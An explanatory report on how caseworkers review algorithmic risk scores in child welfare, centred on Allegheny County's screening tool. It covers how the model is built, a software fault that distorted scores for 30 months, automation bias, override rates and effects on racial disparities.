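# Human oversight of algorithmic decision support in child welfare and other public services

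## What a risk score is, and what human review is supposed to do

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives an official a score, ranking or written summary to weigh before deciding a case. Child welfare agencies use it to choose which families to investigate, police forces to judge how much protection a victim of domestic violence needs, and benefit offices to pick which claims to check. The official usually makes the final decision. This is called human oversight, which means that a person can examine, reject or change a system's recommendation before it takes effect. European law requires it for some systems, and agencies elsewhere often adopt it by choice. It works only if a busy caseworker can tell when a score is wrong and does something about it.

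Much of the research on whether staff manage this comes from American child protection, where the tools are spreading. The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) promotes them. Its *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) describes them as more accurate, more consistent and much less laborious than the manual checklists that most agencies still use. ACF has also awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot them. Indiana, one of the ten, expects roughly $600,000, according to the Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026). In Los Angeles County, the last regional office joined a "risk stratification" pilot in June 2026, according to the county Department of Children and Family Services' *Report Addendum No.1* (2026).

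### From the hotline call to the decision

Suppose a teacher calls a child abuse hotline about a five-year-old who came to school hungry and said nobody had been home the night before. The law requires teachers, like doctors and police officers, to report suspected abuse or neglect. What happens after the call varies by county. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the steps in one large county in the western United States.

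A hotline worker records what the teacher knows in the county's case management system. A hotline supervisor then sorts the reports. If a child is in immediate danger, a caseworker or the police take over at once. If the call has nothing to do with abuse or neglect, the supervisor closes it or passes it to another office. Most other reports go to a screening team. State law makes this one eligible because a child under six lives in the home.

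The team consists of a supervisor or administrator and up to three caseworkers, who review reports several times a month on top of their main jobs. They meet for an hour and review up to four reports, spending about 15 minutes on each. They read the hotline worker's notes, any earlier reports about the family and their outcomes, and criminal and court records. They can screen the report out, in which case the agency closes it without an investigation. Or they can screen it in for either an informal family assessment or a formal investigation that must end in a finding. If a report is screened in, a caseworker meets the child and the family and has 60 days to decide on a response.

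Where researchers have timed the review process, teams usually spend no more than about 15 minutes on a report. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Across 207 reports, reviews averaged 12 minutes and ranged from 1 to 40. Teams spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on a first discussion. For *Sibyl* (2021), a project to make risk models easier to use, researchers observed meetings in a Colorado county and found that each review took five to ten minutes, with a decision after one or two minutes of discussion.

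Hotline callers often do not know or do not mention key details, and when parents are fighting over custody it is hard to tell whom to believe. Meanwhile, a family's file may hold records of years of contact with several agencies. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) notes that reviewing the full history of everyone named in one call could take hours, and that staff often decide without visiting or speaking to the family.

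American agencies received an estimated 4.365 million reports in the 2024 federal fiscal year and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017, according to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026). Of the children whose cases they investigated or assessed, agencies confirmed 15.8 percent as victims. The other investigations were not all needless, because many states send milder cases down a track that ends without any finding, and investigators often cannot establish what happened.

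Some decisions to screen out a report are plainly wrong, and a child may then stay with someone who is hurting them. States recorded 1,773 deaths from maltreatment in 2024, according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026), though they count such deaths inconsistently. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) calculates from California data for 2014 to 2019 that most children whom the authorities confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

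A needless investigation burdens a family and often stigmatizes it, and these harms can fall on poor and minority households. If a formal investigation ends in a mistaken finding against a parent, the parent's name usually goes on a state registry, which can bar them from certain jobs.

The agency hears much more about one of these mistakes than the other. When a child dies after staff screened out a call, the press and politicians ask why, and Haim and Vaithianathan expect agencies to over-investigate as a result. Other failures are harder to notice, because a family often never learns that anyone reported it, and the team that screened out the report may never learn how the child fared unless somebody calls again.

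### How records become a score from 1 to 20

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate the likelihood of a specified event, called the target outcome. In the child welfare tools most relevant here, the target outcome is a child's removal from home within two years of a report.

The western county's tool shows how developers build one. They started with about 221,500 records from 2010 to 2014, each pairing one child with one report. For every record they assembled 460 facts that the agency already held: demographic details, the household's past contact with child welfare, some data from social services. They left out direct indicators of race and disability. They also knew, since the years had passed, whether the agency had removed each child within 24 months. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight, adds up the weighted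 facts for a child and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀))

Each x is a fact about the household and each b is its weight. The developers used a version called LASSO, which penalises large weights and so drives the weights of uninformative facts to zero. Most of the predictive power came from the household's child welfare history.

The model, by design, does not use the current report. The five-year-old in the example would get the same score if the teacher had called about a broken arm. This is a major difference between a predictive risk model and the older checklists, in which a worker answers questions about the case and adds up points.

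Staff work with a score instead of the raw probability. The developers rank the probabilities for a set of past cases from lowest to highest and divide them into 20 groups of equal size. A new child's score is the number of the group their probability falls into, so a 20 means that the estimated risk would have been in the top twentieth of those past cases. Risk does not rise evenly from one score to the next. In Douglas County, when Eiermann and colleagues collected their data, scores below 9 corresponded to a less than 5 percent chance of removal and a score of 20 to a 35 percent chance. Two children who both score 19 can differ more in risk than a child who scores 6 and a child who scores 10.

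Developers test such a model's accuracy on records they did not use to fit it, and the two sets of records must be strictly separate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first accuracy figures for the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were too high, mainly because siblings from the same report appeared in both sets.

One standard measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen child whom the agency later removed than to a randomly chosen child whom it did not remove. The western county's model has an AUC of 0.76, so it ranks about 76 in 100 such pairs correctly, compared with 50 for random guessing.

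Calibration is how closely a model's estimated probabilities match actual rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 children each a 35 percent chance of removal, the agency goes on to remove about 35 of them. A model can rank children well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every probability in a well-calibrated model would not change the order of the children or the AUC, but the probabilities would be far too low. A model can also be well calibrated for children in general and badly calibrated for some of them, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues test whether a given score corresponds to the same removal rate in every racial group. They found that the rates differed in their copy of Allegheny County's first model. Among children the county had investigated, 50 percent of Black children with a score of 20 were removed, compared with 30 percent of White children with that score.

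One argument for giving staff these scores is that past decisions often didn't match them. *Douglas County Methodology* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020) describes a feasibility study in which the developers scored old reports and found that staff had screened out a large proportion of the highest-risk children and screened in a large proportion of the lowest-risk ones. Haim and Vaithianathan likewise report that the score predicted removal in the western county and that staff decisions did not. (Vaithianathan led the tool's development.) These comparisons are suggestive, but they somewhat favour the model because staff were deciding whether an allegation met the legal standard for an investigation, not forecasting removals.

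### Three ways for a score to be wrong

People who complain that a score was wrong can mean quite different things, and a reviewer's chance of noticing depends on which.

Human review is most clearly useful when the input data is wrong. For example, a database query might fail and return zero earlier reports for a family that has had nine, or a clerk might attach a stranger's conviction to the father's file. The model then calculates correctly from false facts. A reviewer can catch such errors if they can open the underlying records and have time to read them. In the first example, they would find nine reports in the file and notice that a score of 3 looks odd. The reviewer doesn't need to know statistics, only roughly what a family with that history tends to score.

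A score can also rest on correct data and a well-calibrated model and still suggest the wrong outcome for a particular child. If a score of 20 means a 35 percent chance of removal, about 65 of every 100 children with that score will stay at home. Those 65 scores may look like errors in hindsight, but there was no flaw for anyone to find at the time. The same is true for the few low-scoring children whom the agency later removes. Removal is rare. Among children in the reports that the western county's teams screened after the tool arrived, about 2 percent were removed within two years. No model of a rare event can avoid such cases, and no reviewer can identify them from the score alone.

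A reviewer can bring in facts that the model never had, most importantly the allegation itself. A child with no history may score 1 on the morning after a neighbour saw an adult beat them. That score is a fair summary of the records, so a team that screens in the report is making a better estimate from more information, not correcting a miscalculation. This is the main reason the tools' developers want a person in the process. Chouldechova and colleagues write that full automation is "out of the question" as long as the model can miss acute incidents that the caller describes.

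The outcome a model predicts may not be the one an agency most needs to know about. An agency wants to prevent serious harm to children, but it has no complete record of that harm, so developers use removal from the home instead. This choice was sensible because removals are recorded and usually signal grave concern. Call screeners also do not decide on removals, which lowers the risk that they bring about the outcome the model predicts. But removal depends on who gets reported, who gets investigated, and what a caseworker and a court conclude. A child can suffer badly and stay at home, while another may need a visit and some help with no prospect of removal.

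Chouldechova and colleagues propose an "oracle test" to identify the problems that better accuracy would not solve. In this thought experiment, an oracle predicts perfectly which children will enter foster care. Even then, one would not know whether the agency had removed the right children in the past, or whether an investigation would help a particular child. The second question is harder than it looks because the decision to investigate can itself change the outcome, a problem central to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019). An investigation may bring a family help that keeps it together, or it may be the first step towards removing the child.

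A reviewer can allow for what the score misses in a single case, for instance by screening in a low-scoring family that needs support, but only if they know which outcome the score predicts and don't take it for a general measure of danger. Screeners who see one case at a time can't tell whether the choice of outcome distorts the scores of a whole group of families. Detecting that requires comparing thousands of outcomes, many of which are missing. The Allegheny data had 76,964 records, but the developers could train and test on only the 46,503 that staff had screened in, because for most of the others nobody knew what an investigation would have led to.

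### Following too much and following too little

Researchers use several terms for failures of review, and not always in the same way. Over-trust is the attitude of having more confidence in a system than its accuracy warrants, while over-reliance is the behaviour of following its output when the output is wrong and available information shows this. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A screener may think little of a score but follow it anyway because departing from it requires a supervisor's approval. Another may trust the tool too much but not over-rely on it, because the scores happened to be right.

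Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for information. It leads to two types of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not flag a problem. For example, a team sees a score of 2, skims the file and misses a pattern of injuries. In an error of commission, a person acts because the machine wrongly flagged a problem, as when a stranger's record raises a family's score to 19 and the team sends an investigator to their home. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a system's output even when it is useful.

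The ideas of automation bias and algorithm aversion are both older than risk scores in child welfare. Automation bias comes largely from studies of highly automated cockpits, where pilots relied on automated cues instead of staying watchful and looking for information themselves. Algorithm aversion comes from research on forecasting, in which people who had to predict sales, or how well applicants would do on an MBA course, avoided a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. Some did so even when they had evidence that the model was still more accurate than human judgement. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) suggest in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the type of task helps to explain the contrast. Pilots and doctors are mostly working out what is true now, which has a right answer, while forecasters see their model fail because every method of predicting the future sometimes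 does.

Hotline screening has features of both. Screeners can check the family's record, like an instrument panel, but whether a child will be removed within two years has to be forecast. Staff could therefore show either tendency, or some could show one and some the other. Earlier studies suggest that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, which is a concern for a team that has to screen four reports in an hour. They also suggest that holding people accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias.

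A good reviewer need not follow a good score every time. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish trusting a score from adhering to it. For example, a screener may fully believe that a family is at high long-term risk and still screen out the report because a colleague investigated the same allegation last month.

### What an override rate can show

An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Agencies can count overrides easily, but the count does not measure oversight. Simple arithmetic shows why many overrides need not mean that reviewers are vigilant, or few that they are rubber-stamping.

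Take a system that makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and give it to three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations put right | Right recommendations spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Overrides with some skill | 50 | 40 | 10 | 70 |

The random reviewer and the skilled reviewer have the same override rate, 5 percent, but the random reviewer adds 40 errors to the system's 100, while the skilled reviewer removes 30. A reviewer who never overrides the system does better than one who overrides it at random.

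The effect of review on errors depends on how many overrides are corrective, meaning that they replace an output that was wrong. In this example, the number of remaining errors is 100, plus the number of overrides, minus twice the number of corrective ones. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are corrective. That is hard to achieve when nine in ten recommendations are right, because a reviewer who chose cases at random would pick a wrong recommendation only a tenth of the time.

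The break-even point moves if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose an agency considers a missed case five times as bad as a needless investigation. Then it makes sense to override a recommendation to screen out if the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in six, but to override a recommendation to screen in only if that chance exceeds five in six. A careful team using these thresholds would override many correct recommendations to screen out, so it might look worse than the algorithm if all errors were counted equally.

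To run this calculation on real decisions, a researcher has to know which recommendations were wrong, and usually nobody knows. Outcomes are mostly missing for screened-out reports, a high score was not necessarily mistaken just because the child was never removed, and the target outcome may be the wrong standard for judging a recommendation. Faulty input data is the exception, because someone can rerun the model on corrected data and see what the score should have been. A technical fault in Allegheny County's tool let researchers compare the faulty and corrected scores for thousands of real calls.

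## Allegheny County: what call screeners did when the scores were wrong

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. For the next two and a half years, a software fault replaced facts about families with zeros in the model's inputs, which made many of the scores that call screeners saw wrong. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could open the records that were missing from the model's inputs.

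### The tool and the fault

Allegheny screeners do most of their work on a call before they see a score. They take down what the caller knows, look up the people involved using Client View, a program that displays records from several county services, and rate the children's risk and safety. They run the tool only after these steps, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). They then consult a supervisor about whether to screen the report in.

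The first version of the tool contained two models. The placement model estimated the probability that a child would be removed from home within two years. The re-referral model estimated the probability that someone would report the child again in that time if staff screened out the current call. Each model gave each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest of these scores. In the county's example, an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger one scores 7 and 11, and the screen displays 15. The screener could not tell which child or model the score came from.

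If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the words "mandatory screen-in" also appeared. A supervisor could still screen the report out, and the county documented and reviewed these overrides. Even a re-referral score of 20 did not trigger the flag. The developers chose the threshold to flag as many as possible of the families in which a child had died or nearly died. On past records, it would have flagged 24 percent of all reports and about half of the reports involving these families.

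The tool drew more than 800 facts from county databases to calculate a score, and 112 of them affected the result. Some of the live queries wrongly returned zero, including queries about a family's past contact with child welfare. De-Arteaga and colleagues call the number on the screen the shown score, and they call the number the model produces from corrected inputs the assessed score. The two scores also differed in some cases because records changed after a call, for example when staff identified a different adult as the perpetrator. The researchers think these changes affected scores much less than the false zeros did.

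In 2022, De-Arteaga and colleagues published a count of scoring errors in 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. The shown score was too low for 53 percent of the reports, too high for 24 percent and right for 22 percent. Most errors were small, and only about a tenth of cases were off by more than five points. But even a small error could push a placement score below 18 and remove the flag, so the fault affected the flag much more severely than the scores. The flag should have appeared on 2,849 reports and was missing from 1,958 of them, or 69 percent. Only 41 reports were flagged by mistake.

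### Same number on the screen, different decisions

The first study of these decisions, from 2020, covers 11,802 reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues left out reports on which staff had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse or bodily injury, which the law requires the county to investigate. They compared reports for which screeners saw similar scores. If screeners had just followed the score, they would have screened in the same share of reports whether the score was right or wrong.

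Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call screeners screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then visited the families and offered services to more than half of the underestimated families in this band and 15 percent of the rest. The county had told screeners not to share scores with investigators, so the investigators were probably not just reacting to the scores.

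The results were similar for reports that should have carried the mandatory flag. Staff screened in about the same share of these reports no matter how low the displayed score was, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They screened in these reports about as often as correctly scored reports with the same displayed score, except in the top band, where they screened in fewer. They screened in 66 percent of all reports shown as mandatory, against 57 percent of those wrongly shown as mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this gap as a sign that staff could recognise a false flag, but it rests on very few cases. If the 2020 data include about 41 false flags, as the 2022 data do, the 57 percent has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, so the true rate could easily be 66 percent or higher.

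By a rough estimate from these figures, only around 6 percent of the overrides corrected a scoring error. In the 2022 data, the flag appeared on 932 reports. If staff screened out a third of these, they overrode about 320 flags, of which perhaps 18 were false.

The other 300 were not necessarily mistakes, because a "correct" score in these studies is only the score the model should have produced, not the truth about the child. In the developers' historical data, 22 percent of the children the flag would have covered entered care within two years. A supervisor may well have been right to screen out a correctly flagged report, and a screener who investigated a family whose score was too low may have done so unnecessarily.

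A screener who ignored the score and judged each family from its file would also investigate more of the underestimated families, because their files really are worse. The pattern at scores of 11 to 15 therefore looks the same whether staff noticed errors in the score or ignored it. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether the tool changed decisions at all.

### The 2022 reanalysis

In 2022 De-Arteaga and colleagues returned to the data with a logistic regression on 23,626 reports, 12,680 from before the launch and 10,946 from after it. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

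log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂M + D × (b₃ + b₄S + b₅M + b₆High + b₇Low + b₈False + b₉Missing) + month + screener + allegations

p is the probability that staff screen in a report, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. S is the assessed score. M is 1 if the report should have carried the flag and 0 if not. D is 1 for reports after the launch, so the terms in the brackets apply only then. High is 1 if the shown score was above the assessed score, and Low is 1 if it was below. False is 1 if the flag appeared by mistake, and Missing is 1 if it should have appeared but did not. The last three terms adjust for the time of year, differences in strictness between screeners, and what the caller alleged.

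Raising e to the power of a coefficient turns it into an odds ratio. A report with a 50 percent chance of an investigation has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.70 raises those odds to 1.70, which is a 63 percent chance.

| Term | Coefficient | Odds ratio | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more point of assessed score (S) | 0.064 | 1.07 | 1.06 to 1.08 |
| Report merits a flag (M) | −0.216 | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
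| After the launch (D) | −0.620 | 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.77 |
| Change in the effect of a point after the launch (S × D) | −0.002 | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.02 |
| Change in the effect of meriting a flag after the launch (M × D) | 1.170 | 3.22 | 2.68 to 3.88 |
| Shown score too high | 0.174 | 1.19 | 1.07 to 1.32 |
| Shown score too low | 0.530 | 1.70 | 1.52 to 1.90 |
| False flag | 0.721 | 2.06 | 0.98 to 4.32 |
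| Missing flag | −0.220 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.93 |

The first five rows are about the change that came with the tool. Even before the launch, when nobody could see a score, each extra point of assessed score went with 7 percent higher odds of an investigation. After it, the odds fell by almost half for reports that did not merit a flag. For reports that did, the two changes multiply (0.54 × 3.22), and the odds rose by a factor of about 1.7. In raw figures, staff screened in 77 percent of the reports that merited a flag, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the others, down from 61 percent. (The 2020 study put the overall rate much lower, at about 45 percent, so the changes are a better guide than the levels.)

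Staff do not seem to have been following the flag. More than two thirds of the flags never appeared, and in the raw figures staff screened in about the same share of these reports with the flag as without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the scores staff saw for most of these families were still fairly high, and that the tool's introduction may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

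A change in county rules may also have contributed. In 2020 the researchers attributed the rise to the tool because they saw no policy change around its launch, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes one. Staff sometimes make a "field screen", a check on the child's safety before they decide whether to open a full investigation. The county used to require one before screening out any report that involved a child of six or younger. When it introduced the tool, it lowered that age to three and added other triggers, including a family's fourth report in two years if nobody had yet investigated.

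Families with many reports tend to have high assessed scores, so the new rule could have raised their screen-in rate whatever score was shown. It could even have protected them from the fault if staff counted earlier reports from the file and not from the model's faulty inputs. Neither study separates the rule's effect from the tool's, so the before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

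The last two rows of the table show the effect of the flag itself. Among reports that should have been flagged, a missing flag lowered the odds of an investigation by 20 percent, for the same assessed score and direction of error in the shown score. The estimate is fairly precise, with an interval of 7 to 31 percent. Taken at face value, it would lower the chance of an investigation from 77 percent to about 73 percent. Over 1,958 missing flags, that is about 80 families whom staff would otherwise have investigated.

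A false flag roughly doubled the odds, but with 41 cases the interval runs from no effect to more than a fourfold increase. When staff screened in a falsely flagged report, the odds that investigators offered services or reopened an old case were about a quarter of those for comparable reports (0.24, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.72). This suggests that some false flags led to needless investigations. Neither result met the stricter significance threshold that De-Arteaga and colleagues had set, and they conclude only that staff showed a slight tendency toward automation bias when a flag appeared.

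Even that may overstate how much staff believed the flag, since some may have followed it only to avoid asking a supervisor for approval.

### What the fault did not change at random

The strangest result in the table is for scores that were too low. Suppose two families should both have scored 15, but the screen shows 15 for the first and 10 for the second. Screeners were more likely to investigate the second family, with odds 1.7 times as high. The lower number should, if anything, have made them less likely to investigate, so the second family must have differed from the first in some way that the assessed score missed.

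De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the fault did not affect calls at random. They trained two models to predict the gap between shown and assessed scores from other data about the case, and both did much better than chance. The researchers and the county could not reproduce the fault, so they could not calculate how it would have affected calls from before the launch.

The fault could single out some families, because only those with something on file can lose points from a false zero. Two families can have the same assessed score of 15 for different reasons, and the family with more on file may also be the one whose present situation worries a screener more.

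The recalculation could also have created part of the pattern. Investigations add information to a family's records. If the corrected inputs included details that staff entered after screening a report in, the investigation itself would have raised some assessed scores. It would then look as if screeners had noticed that the original scores were too low. This effect is small if the researchers are right that later changes to the records mattered little.

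The odds ratio of 1.70 therefore combines the effect of displaying too low a score, which may have been harmful, with the effect of whatever made these families different. Suppose that with the correct score on the screen, staff would have investigated these families at 2.5 times the odds of the comparison group. The fault would then have prevented some investigations, and the table would still show 1.70. We can't determine from the data whether the fault caused harm, or how much.

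The study does show that screeners did not just follow the score they were shown, and that the families they screened in despite a low score often did need attention. When staff screened in a report whose score was too low, the odds that investigators offered services or reopened a case were 2.8 times those for a correctly scored report with the same assessed score.

But this does not show that screeners picked out enough of these families. Investigators can also find a lot of need in a group because screeners held it to a stricter standard and sent on only the clearest cases. We would expect the same result if the low scores made staff more reluctant to send cases on.

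An experiment would settle the matter, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to deliberately show screeners wrong scores about real children. They argue that real decisions made during a real fault are better evidence than a laboratory exercise with invented calls. That seems right for whether staff follow a score blindly, but it is less convincing for how much a score influences them, because the lack of randomisation matters most there.

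### Records, training and experience

De-Arteaga and colleagues talked to county staff about why the screeners did so well. They offer their explanations as possibilities because they could not vary the conditions to test them.

When the model received a zero for earlier reports, screeners could still find the true number in the county's data system. They also heard or read the allegation, which the first version of the model did not use. They had some time, too. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report an average of 25 to 35 minutes from taking the details of a call to finishing the report for the supervisor. It may also have helped that screeners looked at the file and rated the risk before they ran the tool.

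The second explanation is that many of the screeners had trained before the tool existed and were used to making sense of raw records. If this was the main reason, the protection against wrong scores would fade as newcomers who had always had a score replaced them.

To test this, Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 seniors had each handled at least 300 reports before the launch and 300 after it. The 16 juniors had started after the launch and had each handled at least 300 reports. The other 49, whom they call temporary screeners, together handled a quarter of the reports. All three groups dealt with families of similar average risk and encountered the fault about equally often.

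Cheng and Chouldechova studied 12,981 reports without a flag. They compared reports whose displayed score was too low with reports that had the same displayed score but were scored correctly, adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. They estimated that senior screeners screened in the reports with low scores more often by 13.8 percentage points, junior screeners by 14.8 and temporary staff by 14.0. These estimates are statistically indistinguishable, so screeners who had never worked without the tool compensated for its errors about as much as those who had.

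Juniors did follow the score slightly more closely than seniors in general. Each extra point in the displayed score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance that a senior would screen in a report, and 1.1 percentage points for a junior. From the lowest score to the highest, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Seniors screened in more reports than juniors at every score. Cheng and Chouldechova could not say which group decided better, because they had no reliable record of which children had been maltreated.

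This counts against the idea that only veterans can correct a score, though it does not show that earlier training was useless. The juniors worked in an office where experienced colleagues handled two fifths of the reports, and supervisors took part in their decisions. They may have learned to read the file from people who once had only the file to rely on. Juniors could perform differently in an agency where nobody has worked without a score, and the Allegheny data do not show whether they would.

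None of the three groups reliably adjusted for scores that were too high, so this kind of review gives less protection to families whose risk the model overestimates. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that these errors are harder to spot, or that staff care more about missing a child in danger than about a needless investigation. The second explanation would make sense for a hotline.

### Thirty months without an alarm

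Screeners compensated for many wrong scores one by one. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, they did not know that the tool was broken, and the fault lasted until 1 February 2019, 30 months after the launch. The county had switched to a new version of the model in December 2018, so the fault seems to have carried over to the new version.

De-Arteaga and colleagues write only that the county discovered the fault some time after the launch. They do not say who noticed it or how. They praise the county for being open about the fault, since such problems are common and agencies rarely admit to them. But when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the changes between the first and second versions of the tool in April 2019, it did not mention the fault.

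A screener had little chance of recognising a wrong score. The screen displayed a single number and none of the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying those facts might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged staff from checking the original records. Most errors were only a few points. Screeners had also learned in the county's three-hour training course that a score could reasonably differ from their own view, because it summarised a family's history and left out the current allegation. A screener who saw a 9 and thought the family looked worse had no reason to suspect a faulty database query, and could simply screen in the report. Doing so may have helped to hide the fault, because fewer cases went badly enough for anyone to ask questions.

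Counting overrides would not have exposed the fault either. In February 2018, while the fault was still active, Eubanks (2018), who wrote *Automating Inequality*, criticised the county because staff dismissed about 30 percent of the cases in the highest risk group, and took this as a sign that the tool's error rate was unacceptably high. But about 96 percent of the flags that appeared were ones the model should have produced. The fault mostly kept flags from appearing, so staff had no chance to override them.

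Counting the flags would have been more useful. The developers had forecast that 24 percent of reports would be flagged. In the data from August 2016 to December 2017, only 8.5 percent were, though correct inputs would have produced 26 percent. That gap is much too large to be chance, and anyone could have seen it by comparing the monthly count with the forecast, without knowing anything about a particular family. The county also kept the inputs from every run of the model, and checking a few dozen runs against the case files would probably have revealed the false zeros.

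The county dealt much more quickly with another fault, which was easier to see. In the first months after the launch, the tool could not score children who had no earlier county records, and newborns appeared with a score of 0 on a scale that starts at 1. The county had fixed this by the beginning of December 2016.

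## Allegheny County: how screeners use the score, and the effect on racial disparities

Records of past decisions show how often Allegheny's call screeners departed from a score, but not why. To find out, researchers, most of them from Carnegie Mellon University, visited the hotline office in July 2021 and spent about 37 hours watching and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how these staff work with the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same visits to interpret a statistical comparison between staff decisions and those the algorithm would have made alone. The county provided access and data, and the researchers did the analysis independently.

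The researchers observed only seven recommendations by screeners who had run the tool and 14 decisions by supervisors. The rest of their evidence is what staff said about their work, which did not always match what they did. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but then switched one from screen out to screen in while a researcher watched, because the score was high, though not high enough for the mandatory flag.

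### What screeners know and what they have to guess

By 2021 the county had replaced its first model with one that used the broad type of allegation, such as "caregiver substance abuse", but not the details, which staff relied on heavily. They considered who was calling and why, who really had contact with the child, and whether an old problem still mattered. In one case, a screener set aside a parent's criminal record because it had no new entries for ten years. In another, staff screened in a low-scoring report because a worrying relative was visiting the child, which was not in the model's data.

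A long history can also look worse than it is. Staff described separated parents who repeatedly report each other during a custody dispute, and each report can raise the score. One screener recalled a high score that seemed to come mainly from a father whom the system had wrongly included. He was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score.

Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report with a score of 20. A judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child already in juvenile custody. The screener wanted to screen the report out because they thought an investigation would achieve nothing. Another report scored only 11, but it combined an allegation of drug use, young children, a recent truancy report and serious dental problems. The screener recommended an investigation and said one or two of these facts alone would not have been enough.

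Kawakami and colleagues think these observations confirm De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation that staff coped with the scoring fault by checking scores against information the model lacked. Staff did make such checks during the visits. But apart from the case of the jailed father, they were mostly adding facts to a correctly calculated score, and nobody followed up the cases to see whether staff had decided well.

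The county publishes the model's documentation online but deliberately tells screeners little about it, so that they cannot adjust their entries to get the score they want. Screeners still try to work out how the model scores families. They bet on what a score will be before they run the tool, and some run it twice, once with a family member and once without, to see how much that person affects the score. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 and could not identify any change in the inputs.

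Their guesses were often right, but not always:

| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | They did |
| Younger children raise the score | They did |
| More people on a report raise the score | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Substance abuse records raised it slightly and records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly; the model had stopped using welfare records in 2018 |

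Staff use these beliefs to decide whether a score is "too high". A screener who discounts a score of 17 because they assume the family's six children inflated it is correcting in the wrong direction.

Withholding information about how the score works did not fully prevent staff from adjusting their entries. One participant, who knew that the type of allegation affected the score, avoided entering too many types if they thought this would raise it unfairly. Leaving out types also makes the file less complete for the next reader.

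### When managers watch the overrides

An internal analytics team holds monthly meetings about how often staff override the mandatory flag. Staff did not know of any official limit, but several believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some said they had followed a high score against their own judgement, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". If the score is wrong in such a case, staff are relying on it too much, but not because they trust it too much, so better training about the model's accuracy would do little to prevent this.

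A supervisor who overrides the flag must also write down the reasons. The designers meant this step to make staff reflect and to let them point out scores that looked wrong. Staff found it tedious. They said that replies, when they came, usually explained why the score was right, and some had stopped sending comments. They also thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. If so, the county was losing one of the few ways staff could alert it to another scoring fault.

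Staff also felt pressure from investigators, who complained about cases that did not seem to need investigation. One supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. Investigators do not see the score, so a supervisor who sends them a case because of it cannot easily explain why.

Staff often screened out reports that the tool had flagged, at least in the early years. They screened in 61 percent of flagged reports between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The rate was 47 percent for other reports labelled high risk, 42 percent for those labelled medium and 31 percent for those labelled low. The county treated the low rate for flagged reports as a problem and planned to ask screeners about it. But in the same document, it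 cited workers' willingness to use their own discretion as a reason the tool had had few, if any, harmful side effects.

### What the algorithm would have decided alone

Cheng and colleagues examined whether staff made the tool's decisions more or less racially unequal. The county has never let the algorithm decide alone, so they simulated its decisions for children in reports from August 2016 to May 2018 that staff could choose to screen in or out. They used the corrected scores, not the faulty ones staff had seen, and assumed the algorithm would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more and screen out the rest. The tool's "high risk" label starts at 15, and this cut-off produced an overall screen-in rate fairly close to the real one.

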